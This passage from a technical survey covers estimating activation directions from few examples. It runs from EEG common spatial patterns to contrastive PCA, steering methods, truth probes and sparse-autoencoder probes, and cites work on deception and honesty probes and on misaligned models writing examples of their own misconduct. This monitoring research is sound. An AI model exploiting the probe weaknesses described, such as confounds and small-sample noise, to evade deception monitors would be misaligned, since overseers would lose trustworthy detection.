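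Lu and colleagues tested CSP with as few as two trials per class, using 118 electrodes and five people. With three trials per class, choosing the amount of shrinkage by cross-validation would leave only one each for training, validation and testing. They therefore fitted 30 versions of CSP with different amounts of shrinkage towards the identity and towards other people's data, and summed their scores. The combination beat plain CSP by 8.6% on average for the smaller training sets and by 3.8% for the larger ones.

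In a second experiment, the combination needed 10 trials from the new user to reach a given average accuracy, compared with 20 for a single version chosen by cross-validation and more than 90 for four competing methods. However, the combination also used 280 trials from each of the four other people, so it used far more labelled data in total. The very small p-value that Lu and colleagues report overstates the evidence, because the 1,500 experiments behind it repeatedly drew on the same five people.

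*Multi-subject learning for common spatial patterns in motor-imagery BCI* (2011) pursues the same aim by learning a new user's directions from both that user's data and other people's.

### Outlier trials

S₊ and S₋ are averages, so one bad trial can dominate them. Suppose each class has 50 trials, and one trial has 100 times the usual variance along some direction. The average variance for its class along that direction is then about three times its usual value. CSP would then give a ratio of about 3 even if the other 99 trials showed no difference between the classes.

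Blankertz and colleagues found that one person's best CSP direction came mainly from a single trial in which one electrode had a very high variance. Along that direction, both classes had the same median trial variance.

To address this, Blankertz and colleagues score each direction using medians. They compute the variance of every trial along the direction, take the median for each class, and divide one median by the sum of the two. The direction caused by the outlier trial then scores close to 0.5 and is not selected. This changes only which directions the classifier receives, since the covariances that produced them still include the outlier trial. They add that the outlier often does limited damage to classification anyway, because LDA usually gives such a feature a weight near zero.

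Lu and colleagues divide each trial's covariance by its total variance before averaging, so that high-variance trials don't count more than others. Kawanabe, Vidaurre and colleagues (2009) optimise the worst case over a fixed set of possible covariance matrices. This still leads to a generalised eigenvalue problem, so it is fast to solve. Tomioka, Aihara and Müller fit a regularised logistic regression directly to the trials. They say that this method doesn't require removing outliers first. One of its two forms is closely related to CSP.

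### From electrodes to activations

CSP requires only two sets of vectors, so the derivation applies unchanged to a language model's activations. Filtering removes the class means from EEG, but they remain in activations. A difference in means therefore also changes the ratio, unless one first subtracts each class's own mean.

Model activations have many more dimensions than the EEG recordings in these studies, which had between 22 and 118 channels. A model with 4,096 coordinates would need 40,960 independent activations per class to reach γ = 0.1. With 50 examples per class, as in the running case, subtracting the means leaves 49 directions with variance only in the positive class and 49 with variance only in the negative class. This would happen with any labels, so the variance ratios provide no evidence about the property.

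Rescaling or whitening the coordinates cannot fix this because, as Blankertz and colleagues prove, any invertible linear transformation leaves the results of CSP unchanged. Regularised CSP, like ridge probes, does depend on the scale of the coordinates.

Reducing the number of coordinates first lowers the largest ratio that noise produces, but may not lower it enough. Even with ten coordinates and 50 examples per class, the formula gives a largest ratio of 4 for pure noise, though the typical value in samples this small is a little over 3. The reduction can also discard a concept that lies in low-variance directions, and both families of regularisation would suppress it too.

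Another difference is that an EEG trial contains many time samples, whereas a text often contributes a single activation, whose projection gives a poor estimate of variance. With one direction for each class, as in the two-channel example, even a variance ratio of 100 would allow only 94% accuracy from one activation. Using all the tokens of a text gives a better estimate of its variance, but the number of texts still limits the accuracy of the covariance estimates, as the number of trials does in EEG.

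The smoothness penalty used in regularised CSP makes no sense for a language model. It assumes that neighbouring electrodes record similar activity, and neighbouring coordinates of an activation have no such relation. Borrowing covariances from other data may work better than it does in EEG, because all the activations at one layer of a model share the same coordinates, while people's heads differ. But the EEG studies borrowed recordings of the same two classes, and a new concept would usually have only general text to borrow from. Shrinking both classes' covariances towards the same general covariance pulls every variance ratio towards 1.

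Lotte and Guan describe an earlier method, invariant CSP, which sets K to the covariance of a known disturbance, such as changes in the visual rhythm. They could not test it because it needs extra recordings of the disturbance. For activations, K could come from texts that vary in topic or style but not in the property of interest, which would penalize directions that follow topic or style.

CSP's accuracy on EEG also depends on the frequency band and time window chosen beforehand. Blankertz and colleagues trained on calibration recordings and tested on 13 later cursor-control sessions. The error rate was 23.6% with a fixed band and window, 20.0% when both were chosen automatically for each person, and 17.9% when an experienced researcher chose them. For a language model, the corresponding choices are the layer and token position, and each additional option tried increases the risk of fitting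 noise.

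## Variance contrasts in language-model activations

With 4,096 coordinates and 50 examples per class, the variance ratio that CSP maximises is infinite in dozens of directions, however the examples are labelled. Several methods for language models avoid this by subtracting variances instead of dividing them.

### Ratio or difference

Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, wanted to find patterns that are stronger in a target data set, such as a treatment group, than in a background set, such as a control group. Let S₊ be the target's covariance matrix and S₋ the background's. Contrastive principal component analysis looks for the direction w of length one that maximises

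wᵀS₊w − α(wᵀS₋w),

where the weight α is zero or more. The solution is the leading eigenvector of S₊ − αS₋. This matrix always has eigenvectors with finite eigenvalues, so the method needs no inverse. If the background has no estimated variance along some direction, the ratio there is infinite, but the difference is simply the target's variance.

A finite value can still be pure noise. If both classes have the identity as their true covariance, the true difference is zero in every direction. Yet with 50 examples per class and 4,096 coordinates, S₊ − S₋ has 49 eigenvalues between roughly 65 and 100 and another 49 between −65 and −100. A direction whose variance really differs between the classes would need a variance of about 10 in the target class, instead of 1, to stand out.

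The difference in variance also depends on scale. Suppose one direction has variance 1,000 in both classes, and another has variance 2 in the target and 1 in the background. With 50 examples per class, each estimated variance is typically off by 20%. The estimated difference along the first direction is then 0, give or take 283, while the true difference along the second is 1, so the uninformative direction ranks first about half the time. The ratio of variances would rank these two fixed directions more reliably, because it is about 1 for the first, give or take 0.28, and about 2 for the second.

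Raising α counteracts this bias. At α = 1.5, the first direction scores −500 ± 361, so it outranks the second only about 8% of the time. But if α exceeds 2, the second direction's score is negative, and directions with almost no variance in either class outrank it. According to *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, the method needs a weight only to compensate for high-variance directions in noisy, finite samples. *An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2022) notes that equal weights should be best in theory, but a heavier weight on the background often works better in practice.

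At α = 0, the method is ordinary principal component analysis of the target. For very large α, it is principal component analysis of the target after removing every direction in which the background varies, according to *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (2021). Fifty background examples vary in only 49 directions. If variance were equal in every direction, removing those 49 would remove about 1% of the target's variance, and the background would barely affect the result. Real activations have a few dominant directions that a small sample can locate, so subtracting the background can remove more of the shared variation.

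When S₋ is invertible and α equals the largest variance ratio, the leading eigenvector of S₊ − αS₋ is the CSP direction, and its eigenvalue is zero. In the earlier example with two electrodes, the largest ratio was 4. S₊ − 4S₋ has rows (−15, −30) and (−30, −60), and its leading eigenvector is (2, −1), the direction CSP found. With α = 1, the eigenvectors were the raw electrodes. *Contrastive multiple correspondence analysis (cMCA)* describes an automatic choice of α that aims to maximise the ratio of target variance to background variance. With fewer examples than coordinates, that ratio is unbounded, so the rule cannot choose α without a limit or regularisation. *DPCA* (2017) says there is no rule of thumb for choosing α.

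Two keyword searches of preprints in October 2026 found no study that applied CSP to language-model activations, though two searches could easily miss one. The closest method they found was in *CofactVLA* (2026), a paper on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. The method maximises variance under one covariance matrix while holding variance under another fixed, which leads to the same generalised eigenvalue problem as CSP.

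### Contrastive Covariance Steering

Contrastive Covariance Steering uses a difference of variances to filter a mean difference. Xenos and colleagues designed it to remove confounds such as topic and style from steering vectors. It needs examples of several concepts, one of which is the target:

1. Average the activations over all tokens of each prompt at one layer, so that each prompt contributes one vector.
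2. Compute the mean of each class and then the mean of those class means. Subtract this overall mean from every activation. The target class's mean is now a displacement, δₜ.
3. Compute each class's scatter around the overall mean, S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ. This includes both the variation within the class and the displacement of its mean.
4. Subtract α times the average scatter of the other classes from the target's scatter.
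5. Take the k leading eigenvectors of the result as the columns of a matrix W.
6. Project the displacement onto them, which gives the steering vector v = WWᵀδₜ.

During generation, the method scales v to a chosen fraction of each token's activation length and adds it at one layer.

Having several classes matters in step 4. With two classes, the overall mean is the midpoint of their means, so both scatter matrices contain the same term ¼δδᵀ. At α = 1 these terms cancel, and the filter depends only on the difference between the two covariances. With ten other classes, the penalty on the target's own displacement can be as small as 1% of the reward for it. Consistent with this, adding five to ten other concepts to a single concept-free class clearly improved the scores in an experiment on 20 concepts. The score peaked at 0.814 with 20 added concepts, barely above 0.811 with ten, and was lower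 with 50.

Xenos and colleagues compared the method with six other steering methods on three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters and four domains. One domain came from *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark in which a judge model rates, from 0 to 2, how fully a response includes a concept. The AxBench score also reflects fluency and relevance. The other domains were personality traits, emotions and truthful answers. The fully tuned method had the highest score in all 12 combinations of model and domain. On AxBench, it beat the ordinary mean difference by 0.36 to 0.47 points and the best competitor by 0.28 to 0.32. Some other leads were tiny, such as 83.1 to 82.9 for personality traits on the Llama model. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than the method on AxBench, scoring 0.97 on Llama compared with 0.78.

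A blind study with 23 human raters produced the same ranking as the judge model for the five methods it included. Contrastive Covariance Steering won 58 to 67% of its comparisons with each of the other four. However, most of the 296 responses had only one rater, and raters agreed less about whether a concept was present than about fluency.

Part of the advantage comes from tuning. Xenos and colleagues chose k and α separately for each concept, using three-fold cross-validation on the evaluation prompts (ten per concept in AxBench). They then chose the strength with the highest score, without cross-validation. Most competing methods had only a strength or an angle to tune. With k = 32 and α = 1 fixed for every concept, the method still led in 10 of the 12 settings, but its AxBench scores fell by 0.14 to 0.19.

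The values selected by cross-validation show no consistent pattern. On AxBench, the selected weights ranged from 0 to 300. For three of the seven emotions on Llama, the selected value was α = 0, which removes the contrast with other classes. For 17 of the 50 AxBench concepts on Llama, it was k = 1, so the steering vector points along the leading eigenvector and the mean displacement determines only its sign and length.

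For someone with few examples, the main gap is that Xenos and colleagues do not report how many examples per class they used to estimate the scatter matrices. They varied the number of other concepts but not the number of examples, and they acknowledge that the estimates can become ill-conditioned when data are very scarce. In the running case with equal variances, many of the k leading eigenvectors could be noise. The 12 settings therefore do not show that the method works with 50 examples per class.

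### The planted-topic test

The best evidence that the filter removes confounds comes from the earlier training sets skewed towards one topic. Training on these sets instead of a natural mix of topics lowered the steering score by 46% without projection, but by only 12% with it.

| Vector from the topic-skewed data | Cosine with topic direction | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement from the overall mean | 0.849 | 0.306 |
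| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 0.071 | 0.543 |
| Displacement with the known topic direction removed | 0 | 0.583 |

Without topic labels, the projection closed 86% of the gap between the unfiltered vector and the one built using the known topic direction.

Xenos and colleagues defined the five topics by clustering activations, which made the test easier for the method. The topics were bound to differ along directions with substantial variance, and a variance penalty removes these most easily. It would penalise a confound with a small but consistent effect much less.

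The filter also relies on the other classes varying along the confounding direction. Suppose that all the examples of deception are in formal English and all the other classes are in casual English. Formality then shifts the target class away from the overall mean but varies little within any class. The target's scatter contains the whole squared displacement, while the average scatter of the other classes contains very little of it, so the method treats formality as part of the concept. If some of the other classes contained both formal and casual texts, the filter would have variation in formality to subtract. The results therefore depend on the choice of other classes. The experiment tested only one kind of confound, on ten concepts.

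### Contrast-Consistent Search

An older method, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses pairs but no truth labels. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to test whether language models represent sentences as true or false. Each pair contains a statement and its negation, such as "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green". After centring the activations, a linear probe assigns each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for one and p⁻ for the other. Training minimises the average over pairs of

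(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is the confidence loss, given here in a later, symmetric version. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 are equally consistent but give 0.25. Reversing the probe's direction leaves the loss unchanged, so someone still needs to work out which direction means "true".

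*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested the method on nine data sets with Llama-2-7B, starting each probe from 30 random initialisations. On statements about cities, all the probes reached about 99% accuracy. On other data sets, accuracy depended heavily on the initialisation.

Schouten and Bloem also trained probes on each loss separately. On the city statements, the confidence loss alone gave an average accuracy of 98%, while the consistency loss alone gave 70%. The confidence loss was usually explained as preventing the useless solution in which every probability is 0.5, but the consistency loss still performed poorly when they blocked that solution in other ways. They found that the confidence loss favours directions of high variance. Without it, training can produce a probe along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, where all the probabilities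 are near 0.5 and are therefore consistent whether or not the statements are true.

### Consistency as an eigenvalue problem

Schouten and Bloem therefore argue that consistency should be relative to variance. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the projections of a centred pair onto a direction. A perfectly consistent direction has s⁻ = −s⁺ for every pair, so the sum s⁺ + s⁻ is always zero. Relative consistency compares the size of this sum with the size of the projections themselves, either as a ratio or as a difference:

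ratio = average of (s⁺ + s⁻)² / average of (s⁺² + s⁻²),

difference = average of [(s⁺ + s⁻)² − s⁺² − s⁻²] = average of 2s⁺s⁻.

The ratio is 0 when partners are exact opposites, 1 when they are uncorrelated and 2 when they are identical. The difference is most negative where the covariance between partners is most negative. Both can be solved as eigenvalue problems, so the solution no longer depends on a random starting point. Replacing the sum with the difference within each pair, s⁺ − s⁻, gives the same eigenvectors in the opposite order.

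The ratio has the same small-sample weakness as CSP. With 50 pairs and 4,096 coordinates, there are normally 49 independent directions along which every pair is perfectly opposed, even when the texts are paired at random. The difference remains finite, but its eigenvectors are also noisy.

The table shows some of the accuracies that Schouten and Bloem obtained from activations at the full stop. The last column gives the accuracies for an earlier method, which takes the direction along which the pair differences vary most.

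| Data set | Contrast-Consistent Search, range over 30 starts | Difference form | Ratio form | Top component of pair differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | 98–99% | 99% | 99% | 51% |
| Amazon reviews | 92–93% | 93% | 93% | 53% |
| EntailmentBank | 48–94% | 89% | 90% | 86% |
| SNLI | 81–93% | 87% | 87% | 81% |
| COPA | 47–52% | 48% | 47% | 49% |

On the city statements, the direction of greatest variance in the pair differences was useless, but the second-greatest gave 97%. Ranking directions by consistency relative to variance put the informative one first.

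### When a data set contains more than one contrast

The eigenvalues also provide a check on the data, because one eigenvalue should stand out if the pairs differ consistently in only one respect. Schouten and Bloem saw this pattern for the Amazon reviews, where the task is to classify each review as positive or negative. The eigenvalues were more evenly spread on the data sets where Contrast-Consistent Search gave unreliable results.

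Two eigenvalues stood out for COPA, a collection of questions about everyday causes and effects. Each question gives an event and two possible causes or effects, which form the pair. In one question, a host serves dinner. The plausible effect is that his guests were gracious, and the implausible one is that they went hungry. These answers had projections of −2.3 and 3.2 on the first eigenvector. Schouten and Bloem examined the examples with the largest projections and found that this direction followed sentiment, with unpleasant events at one end and pleasant ones at the other. The second eigenvector identified the plausible answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 probes at 68%.

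In COPA, the two answers often differ in sentiment as well as plausibility. Without labels, the objective doesn't favour plausibility over sentiment. The eigenvalues indicated two strong contrasts, but people had to read the examples to learn what they were. Even a single large eigenvalue doesn't prove that the examples differ in only one property, because two properties that always change together produce only one direction.

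Multiple directions can also be useful. Schouten and Bloem combined city statements with their negations, giving four statements per city. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether they would be true without any negation, and the third separated them by whether they contained "not". These experiments used one layer of one old model, and Schouten and Bloem judged the gaps between eigenvalues by eye.

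### Conceptors as graded filters

A conceptor keeps every direction to some degree, whereas the projection in Contrastive Covariance Steering keeps a direction completely or removes it. Let R be the covariance of a set of activations around a chosen centre. The conceptor is

C = R(R + λI)⁻¹,

which has the same eigenvectors as R. It multiplies the component along an eigenvector with variance ν by a gain of ν/(ν + λ). If λ equals the average variance, a direction with average variance has a gain of 0.5, one with nine times as much has a gain of 0.9, and one with a ninth as much has a gain of 0.1. Directions with zero estimated variance have a gain of zero, so the filter is finite for any number of examples.

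This formula minimises the error in reconstructing the activations plus λ times the squared size of the filter. It favours high-variance directions, whereas LDA discounts them. A conceptor can therefore suppress a concept that lies in low-variance directions. The word-level concepts that Acharya and colleagues studied tended to lie in such directions.

When a conceptor is fitted to two pooled classes, the contribution of the separation between their means lies along (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ. This is the LDA direction with a ridge, by the formula from Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues. Features from this one direction predicted the class better than features from the pooled filter's 20 leading directions in 25 of 30 comparisons. The additional directions were more useful for reconstructing activations.

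### Opposite or neutral examples

The comparison class affects what a conceptor can amplify. For each concept and model, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fitted one filter to examples of the concept and its opposite, and another to examples of the concept and neutral text. They then used the filters to push held-out activations further from the midpoint of the training classes, and measured the effect with a separate classifier. The table shows in how many of the 30 conditions positive examples looked more positive and negative examples more negative, on average.

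| Change to the activations | Fitted with opposite examples | Fitted with neutral examples |
|---|---|---|
| Add the mean difference | 0 | 0 |
| Amplify one conceptor direction | 10 | 2 |
| Amplify 20 conceptor directions | 30 | 7 |

Adding the mean difference always fails this test because it moves every activation the same way. The other results show that opposite examples help when the aim is to strengthen both sides. However, using 20 directions produced average changes of only about 0.03 standard deviations on each side, while adding the mean difference produced a change of 0.29 in one direction. Amplifying each activation's position along the mean difference between opposites also passed in all 30 conditions, though less consistently across subsets of the data. Opposites therefore seem to matter more here than having 20 directions.

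In a second comparison, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested whether pooling opposites gives better directions than using either class alone. Using equal numbers of training examples, they measured how much of the mean difference in unseen texts lay within the 20 leading directions. When they centred each set on its own mean, the pooled directions did better than those from positive examples alone in all 15 combinations of model and concept. When both sets used the same centre, the pooled directions did better in only four. On sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the pooled directions captured 84.6% in both cases, while the positive-only ones rose from 76.8% to 85.5%. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore came from the separation between the means, not from differences in variance.

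A judge model preferred text generated with the full conceptor filter to unsteered text 47.1% of the time, averaged over the concepts and models. The rate was 50.1% for a filter with one direction, 13.4% for adding the mean difference, and 74.4% for prompting the model to express the concept more strongly. The conceptors differ from the mean difference both in their direction and in how they change each activation, so these figures don't show that a variance-based direction is better.

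## Unlabelled, one-sided and synthetic examples

There may be many activations but few labels, because running a model on 40,000 texts takes far less work than labelling them. Even the labelled examples may include hundreds without the property for every one with it. The plentiful data can provide some of the estimates needed to compute a discriminant direction, and a language model can write extra examples of the rare class.

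### Covariance without labels

Suppose a share π of a large collection of texts has the property. The covariance of all their activations together, the total covariance T, is

T = Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ.

For balanced classes, the second term is the ¼δδᵀ given earlier. Write J for δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, the squared distance between the classes in standard deviations. Multiplying T by the LDA direction gives

TΣ⁻¹δ = δ + π(1 − π)Jδ = [1 + π(1 − π)J]δ,

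so T⁻¹δ is Σ⁻¹δ divided by 1 + π(1 − π)J. This changes the length of the vector but not its direction. If δ is known exactly, unlabelled texts from the same distribution can therefore supply the covariance, and the few labels need only supply the class means. With 40,960 independent texts, sampling error in the covariance would lower the alignment by only about 5%.

*Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for balanced classes. After centring and whitening by the total covariance, the best linear probe under a squared loss is exactly half the difference between the class means.

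The argument fails when the estimate δ̂ is noisy. Whitening by T shrinks the true difference between the classes, because T includes the variance that this difference creates. Most of the noise in δ̂ is at right angles to δ, so whitening doesn't shrink it in the same way. The table shows the effect in the worked example from the section on shrinkage, which has 40 high-variance directions and 100 labelled examples per class.

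| Covariance used to correct the mean difference | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Within-class, estimated from the 200 labelled examples with shrinkage | 90% |
| Total, known exactly, half the texts positive | 58% |
| Total, known exactly, 1% of the texts positive | 97% |
| Within-class, known exactly | 99.6% |

With balanced unlabelled data, correcting with the exact T is worse than not correcting at all. The problem doesn't arise when T comes from the labelled examples, because their total covariance contains ¼δ̂δ̂ᵀ, with the same noise as δ̂. Subtracting ¼δ̂δ̂ᵀ from the unlabelled T doesn't solve the problem, because in this example it would remove about 56 from a variance of about 41 along δ̂, leaving it negative.

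It is safer to estimate the covariance from texts in which the property is rare, because the between-class term is scaled by π(1 − π), which is then close to zero. Known negatives are better still because their covariance has no between-class term, but using it assumes that the positives vary in the same way.

Reducing the number of coordinates also helps. For a nearest-centroid classifier on whitened activations, Luthra and colleagues bound the expected error by

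1 − B + (r − B)/m + (1 − B)/(1 − B + 2mB),

where r is the number of coordinates, m is the number of labelled examples per class and B is the squared length of half the whitened mean difference. In the running case with centres 8 apart, B is 0.94. With 4,096 coordinates and 50 examples per class, the middle term alone is 82, so the bound guarantees nothing, and the actual accuracy is about 56%. If ten coordinates held the whole signal, the bound would guarantee an error below 25%, and the actual accuracy would be about 99%.

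Unlabelled text from another distribution can give the wrong covariance. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1 and δ = (10, 2), LDA separated the classes by 2.24 standard deviations and the mean difference separated them by 1.04. If general text had variance 1 along both coordinates, perhaps because its formatting never changes, LDA's covariance correction would leave the separation at 1.04. If general text had variances of 100 and 400, the correction would suppress the second coordinate, which is the more useful one, and reduce the separation to 1.01. Web text and a model's own answers could easily differ this much in some directions.

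### A few positives and thousands of negatives

When both classes have covariance Σ, the earlier formula for the expected squared error of the mean difference becomes

tr(Σ)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋).

Extra negatives reduce only the second term, so at best they halve the error of a balanced set, as doubling the examples in both classes would. Five positives and 1,750 negatives, for example, are about as good as ten of each.

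In the running case, the formula predicts the following AUROC for the mean difference:

| Positive examples | With equally many negatives | With 1,750 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but the usual threshold, midway between the class averages, fails when the classes are unequal in size. Noise in the average of five positives pushes that average far from the negatives, and the midpoint moves with it. In the running case, nearly every new positive would fall on the negative side. A better threshold is one set from held-out negatives, for example so that 1% of them exceed it.

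In a study listed among FAR AI's publications, Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the value of extra negatives on two tasks. Probes read activations from Gemma-2-9b as it processed emails in the spam task, and from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as it answered questions from MASK in the honesty task. MASK is a benchmark that uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then prompts that pressure it to say something else. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples where the model appeared to know the right answer, so that the probes would detect dishonesty rather than ignorance.

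They compared linear probes with attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, and with two other types. Different ways of combining the tokens brought the total to 13 variants. For the five variants with the highest AUROC, using all the negatives instead of a balanced set had these average effects:

| Task and number of positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
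|---|---|---|
| Spam, 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam, 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty, 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty, 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

The AUROC gains shrink with more positives, as the formula predicts. The gains are similar in size partly by luck, since the separation in the running case was arbitrary. Trained probes can also use the negatives to learn which directions vary within a class, so the twofold limit on the gain applies only to the mean difference.

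The benefit of extra negatives did not clearly carry over when Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text messages. With 1–10 positives, extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. With 50–150 positives, they lowered both. A probe trained on many negative emails may learn what ordinary email looks like, which helps little with text messages.

Larger models generally needed fewer positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam task on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that results improved most clearly with model size when there were 1–10 positives. The trend was uneven, and on text messages the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes beat the 4-billion one. They tested only one layer per model, so part of the pattern could reflect how well they chose that layer.

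### Positives written by a model

Tyagi and Heimersheim also gave GPT-4o mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked it to write more. A script rejected exact duplicates and batches of the wrong size. Doubling the number of positives with these synthetic emails raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 for the five best variants, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Tripling worked best on average across all 13 variants. Performance fell at ten and twenty times the original number, particularly when there were very few real emails.

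A simple calculation shows why the best amount can be small. Suppose there are five real positives in the running case and unlimited negatives, and every synthetic positive is shifted by the same vector of length 30, which represents the writing style of the generating model. The squared error is then the sampling variance plus the squared shift of the average:

- With no synthetic examples, it is 819.
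- With one synthetic example for each real one, it is 410 + 225 = 635.
- With 19 for each real one, it is 41 + 812 = 853, which is worse than using none.

With 50 real positives, even one synthetic example for each would increase the error from 82 to 266. The calculation assumes that synthetic texts vary as much as real ones, which is optimistic when the generator has seen only one or two examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim read some of the generated emails and found several that were very similar.

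The effect of adding synthetic examples also depended on the type of probe. A probe that compares an activation's cosine similarity to each of the two class means got much worse as synthetic examples accumulated, as expected if these examples shift the mean of the positive class. Probes built on sparse autoencoders kept improving even at ten and twenty times.

All these results come from spam, which GPT-4o mini can imitate easily. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that a model may struggle to produce varied examples of behaviour at the edge of its abilities. If a misaligned model were the only one able to write examples of its own misconduct, people could not easily check them.

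### Learned dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder learns a new set of coordinates from unlabelled activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of thousands of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one dictionary vector for each active latent. If a single latent corresponds to the property of interest, a few labels may be enough to find that latent.

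The usual probe keeps the k latents whose average activations differ most between the labelled classes and fits a sparse logistic regression to them. This leaves fewer weights to fit, but choosing the latents also uses the labels. If 16,384 latents each fired on a random half of all texts, about 32 of them would perfectly separate five positives from five negatives by chance. Real latents fire less often and are not independent, so the number would differ, but some could still separate the examples by chance.

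In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of sparse-autoencoder probes. They used 113 two-class data sets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B, and varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024. For each data set, they chose the method with the best validation score, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus the autoencoder probes, and compared the test scores of the two choices. Adding the autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any training size, or at any class ratio from 5% to 95% positive.

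This design tests whether adding new probes helps someone who already has good ones. With very few examples, choosing a probe by validation score is unreliable, so a method with a small real advantage might not raise the average. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression directly with an autoencoder probe on data with wrong labels, the autoencoder probe did no better on average.

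It also did worse when the test data changed. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on the French translation. A dictionary latent can therefore seem to match a concept on the labelled data but cover only part of that concept.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, reached a more favourable conclusion using a version of GPT-4o and a dictionary of about half a million latents. Their probes, which used each latent's highest value over all the tokens of a text, generally beat ordinary last-token probes at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers, but did worse on film reviews when labels were few. They also sometimes generalised less well to new languages or formats.

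Part of this advantage may come from using every token. On 60 of their data sets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the share on which autoencoder probes won was 2.2% without pooling over tokens and 19.6% with it. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes had a learned way to pool tokens. Tillman and Mossing did not include such a probe in their comparison.

With few labels, Tillman and Mossing got better results by adding a question after each text, such as whether it contained violence, and training an ordinary probe on the last token. The model then gathers relevant information at that token, which can increase the separation between classes before any direction is estimated. This requires an extra run of the model for each text.

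Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested the idea with plentiful labels, using about 4,000 training prompts. An ordinary linear probe for harmful requests reached an AUROC of 0.999 on new data sets and new methods of evading refusals. Probes on around 20 sparse autoencoder latents fitted the training data but transferred less well. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation also did worse, so the reconstruction had lost some relevant information. The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders partly because of these results.

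The 2026 replies do not overturn the objections to sparse autoencoders. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) say that improved autoencoders, including their own, have answered these objections. Their design beats earlier autoencoders on one benchmark, but they call its gains on the benchmark from Kantamneni and colleagues marginal. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), where the true features are known because the data are artificial, logistic probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. The probes were trained on two million activations, so the gap shows a weakness of the autoencoders but not how the two methods compare when labels are scarce.

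*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that probes using only the best latent were about as accurate on autoencoders with randomly initialised, frozen parts as on fully trained ones. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a labelled concept by chance, so a good probing score is weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned the concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that the positive and negative findings need not conflict, since the studies differ in their latents, pooling, classifiers and baselines. With 50 examples per class, a well-tuned ordinary probe is still the better starting point.

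### Confounds in synthetic pairs

Synthetic pairs can greatly reduce sampling noise, because a generator can write thousands of them and match the partners closely. But any consistent difference between the two sides becomes part of the estimate. If the sides also differ in style by a vector b, the mean difference converges to δ + b. When b is at right angles to δ, the alignment can never exceed

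‖δ‖/√(‖δ‖² + ‖b‖²).

In the running case, δ has length 8. A style difference b of length 6 would limit the alignment to 0.80, well above the 0.53 from 50 real examples per class. The synthetic pairs would do worse than the real examples only if b were longer than 12.8, the typical length of the sampling noise. However, style often varies widely in real text, so a style error can harm a detector more than noise of the same length spread over thousands of directions.

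Adding model-written positives to human-written negatives is especially risky, because authorship then predicts the label. In a data set of human and ChatGPT text, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent that fired mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. A probe trained on last-token activations could learn this difference instead of anything about the content.

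Combining data sets from different sources causes a similar problem. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another, and found that a question-mark latent separated them well because only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find such faults with an ordinary probe by looking at the texts it scored highest.

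If the same model wrote both sides under the same instructions, much of its style would cancel in the subtraction. Different instructions can be a confound. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) describes an earlier probe that compared a model's activations on simple facts under instructions to be honest or dishonest. The probe generalised surprisingly well to cases such as concealing insider trading, but its training labels also indicated which instruction the model had received.

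More synthetic data of the same kind cannot separate the two. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* examined eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies or deception and found that they differed most in what their training data contained. Some probes presented as deception detectors had effectively learned from examples of lying. The largest training set had 129,776 responses.

A few real examples can correct part of the mismatch. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports that adding 32 labelled examples from the target data raised a probe's average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97.

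## Directions for detection and directions for steering

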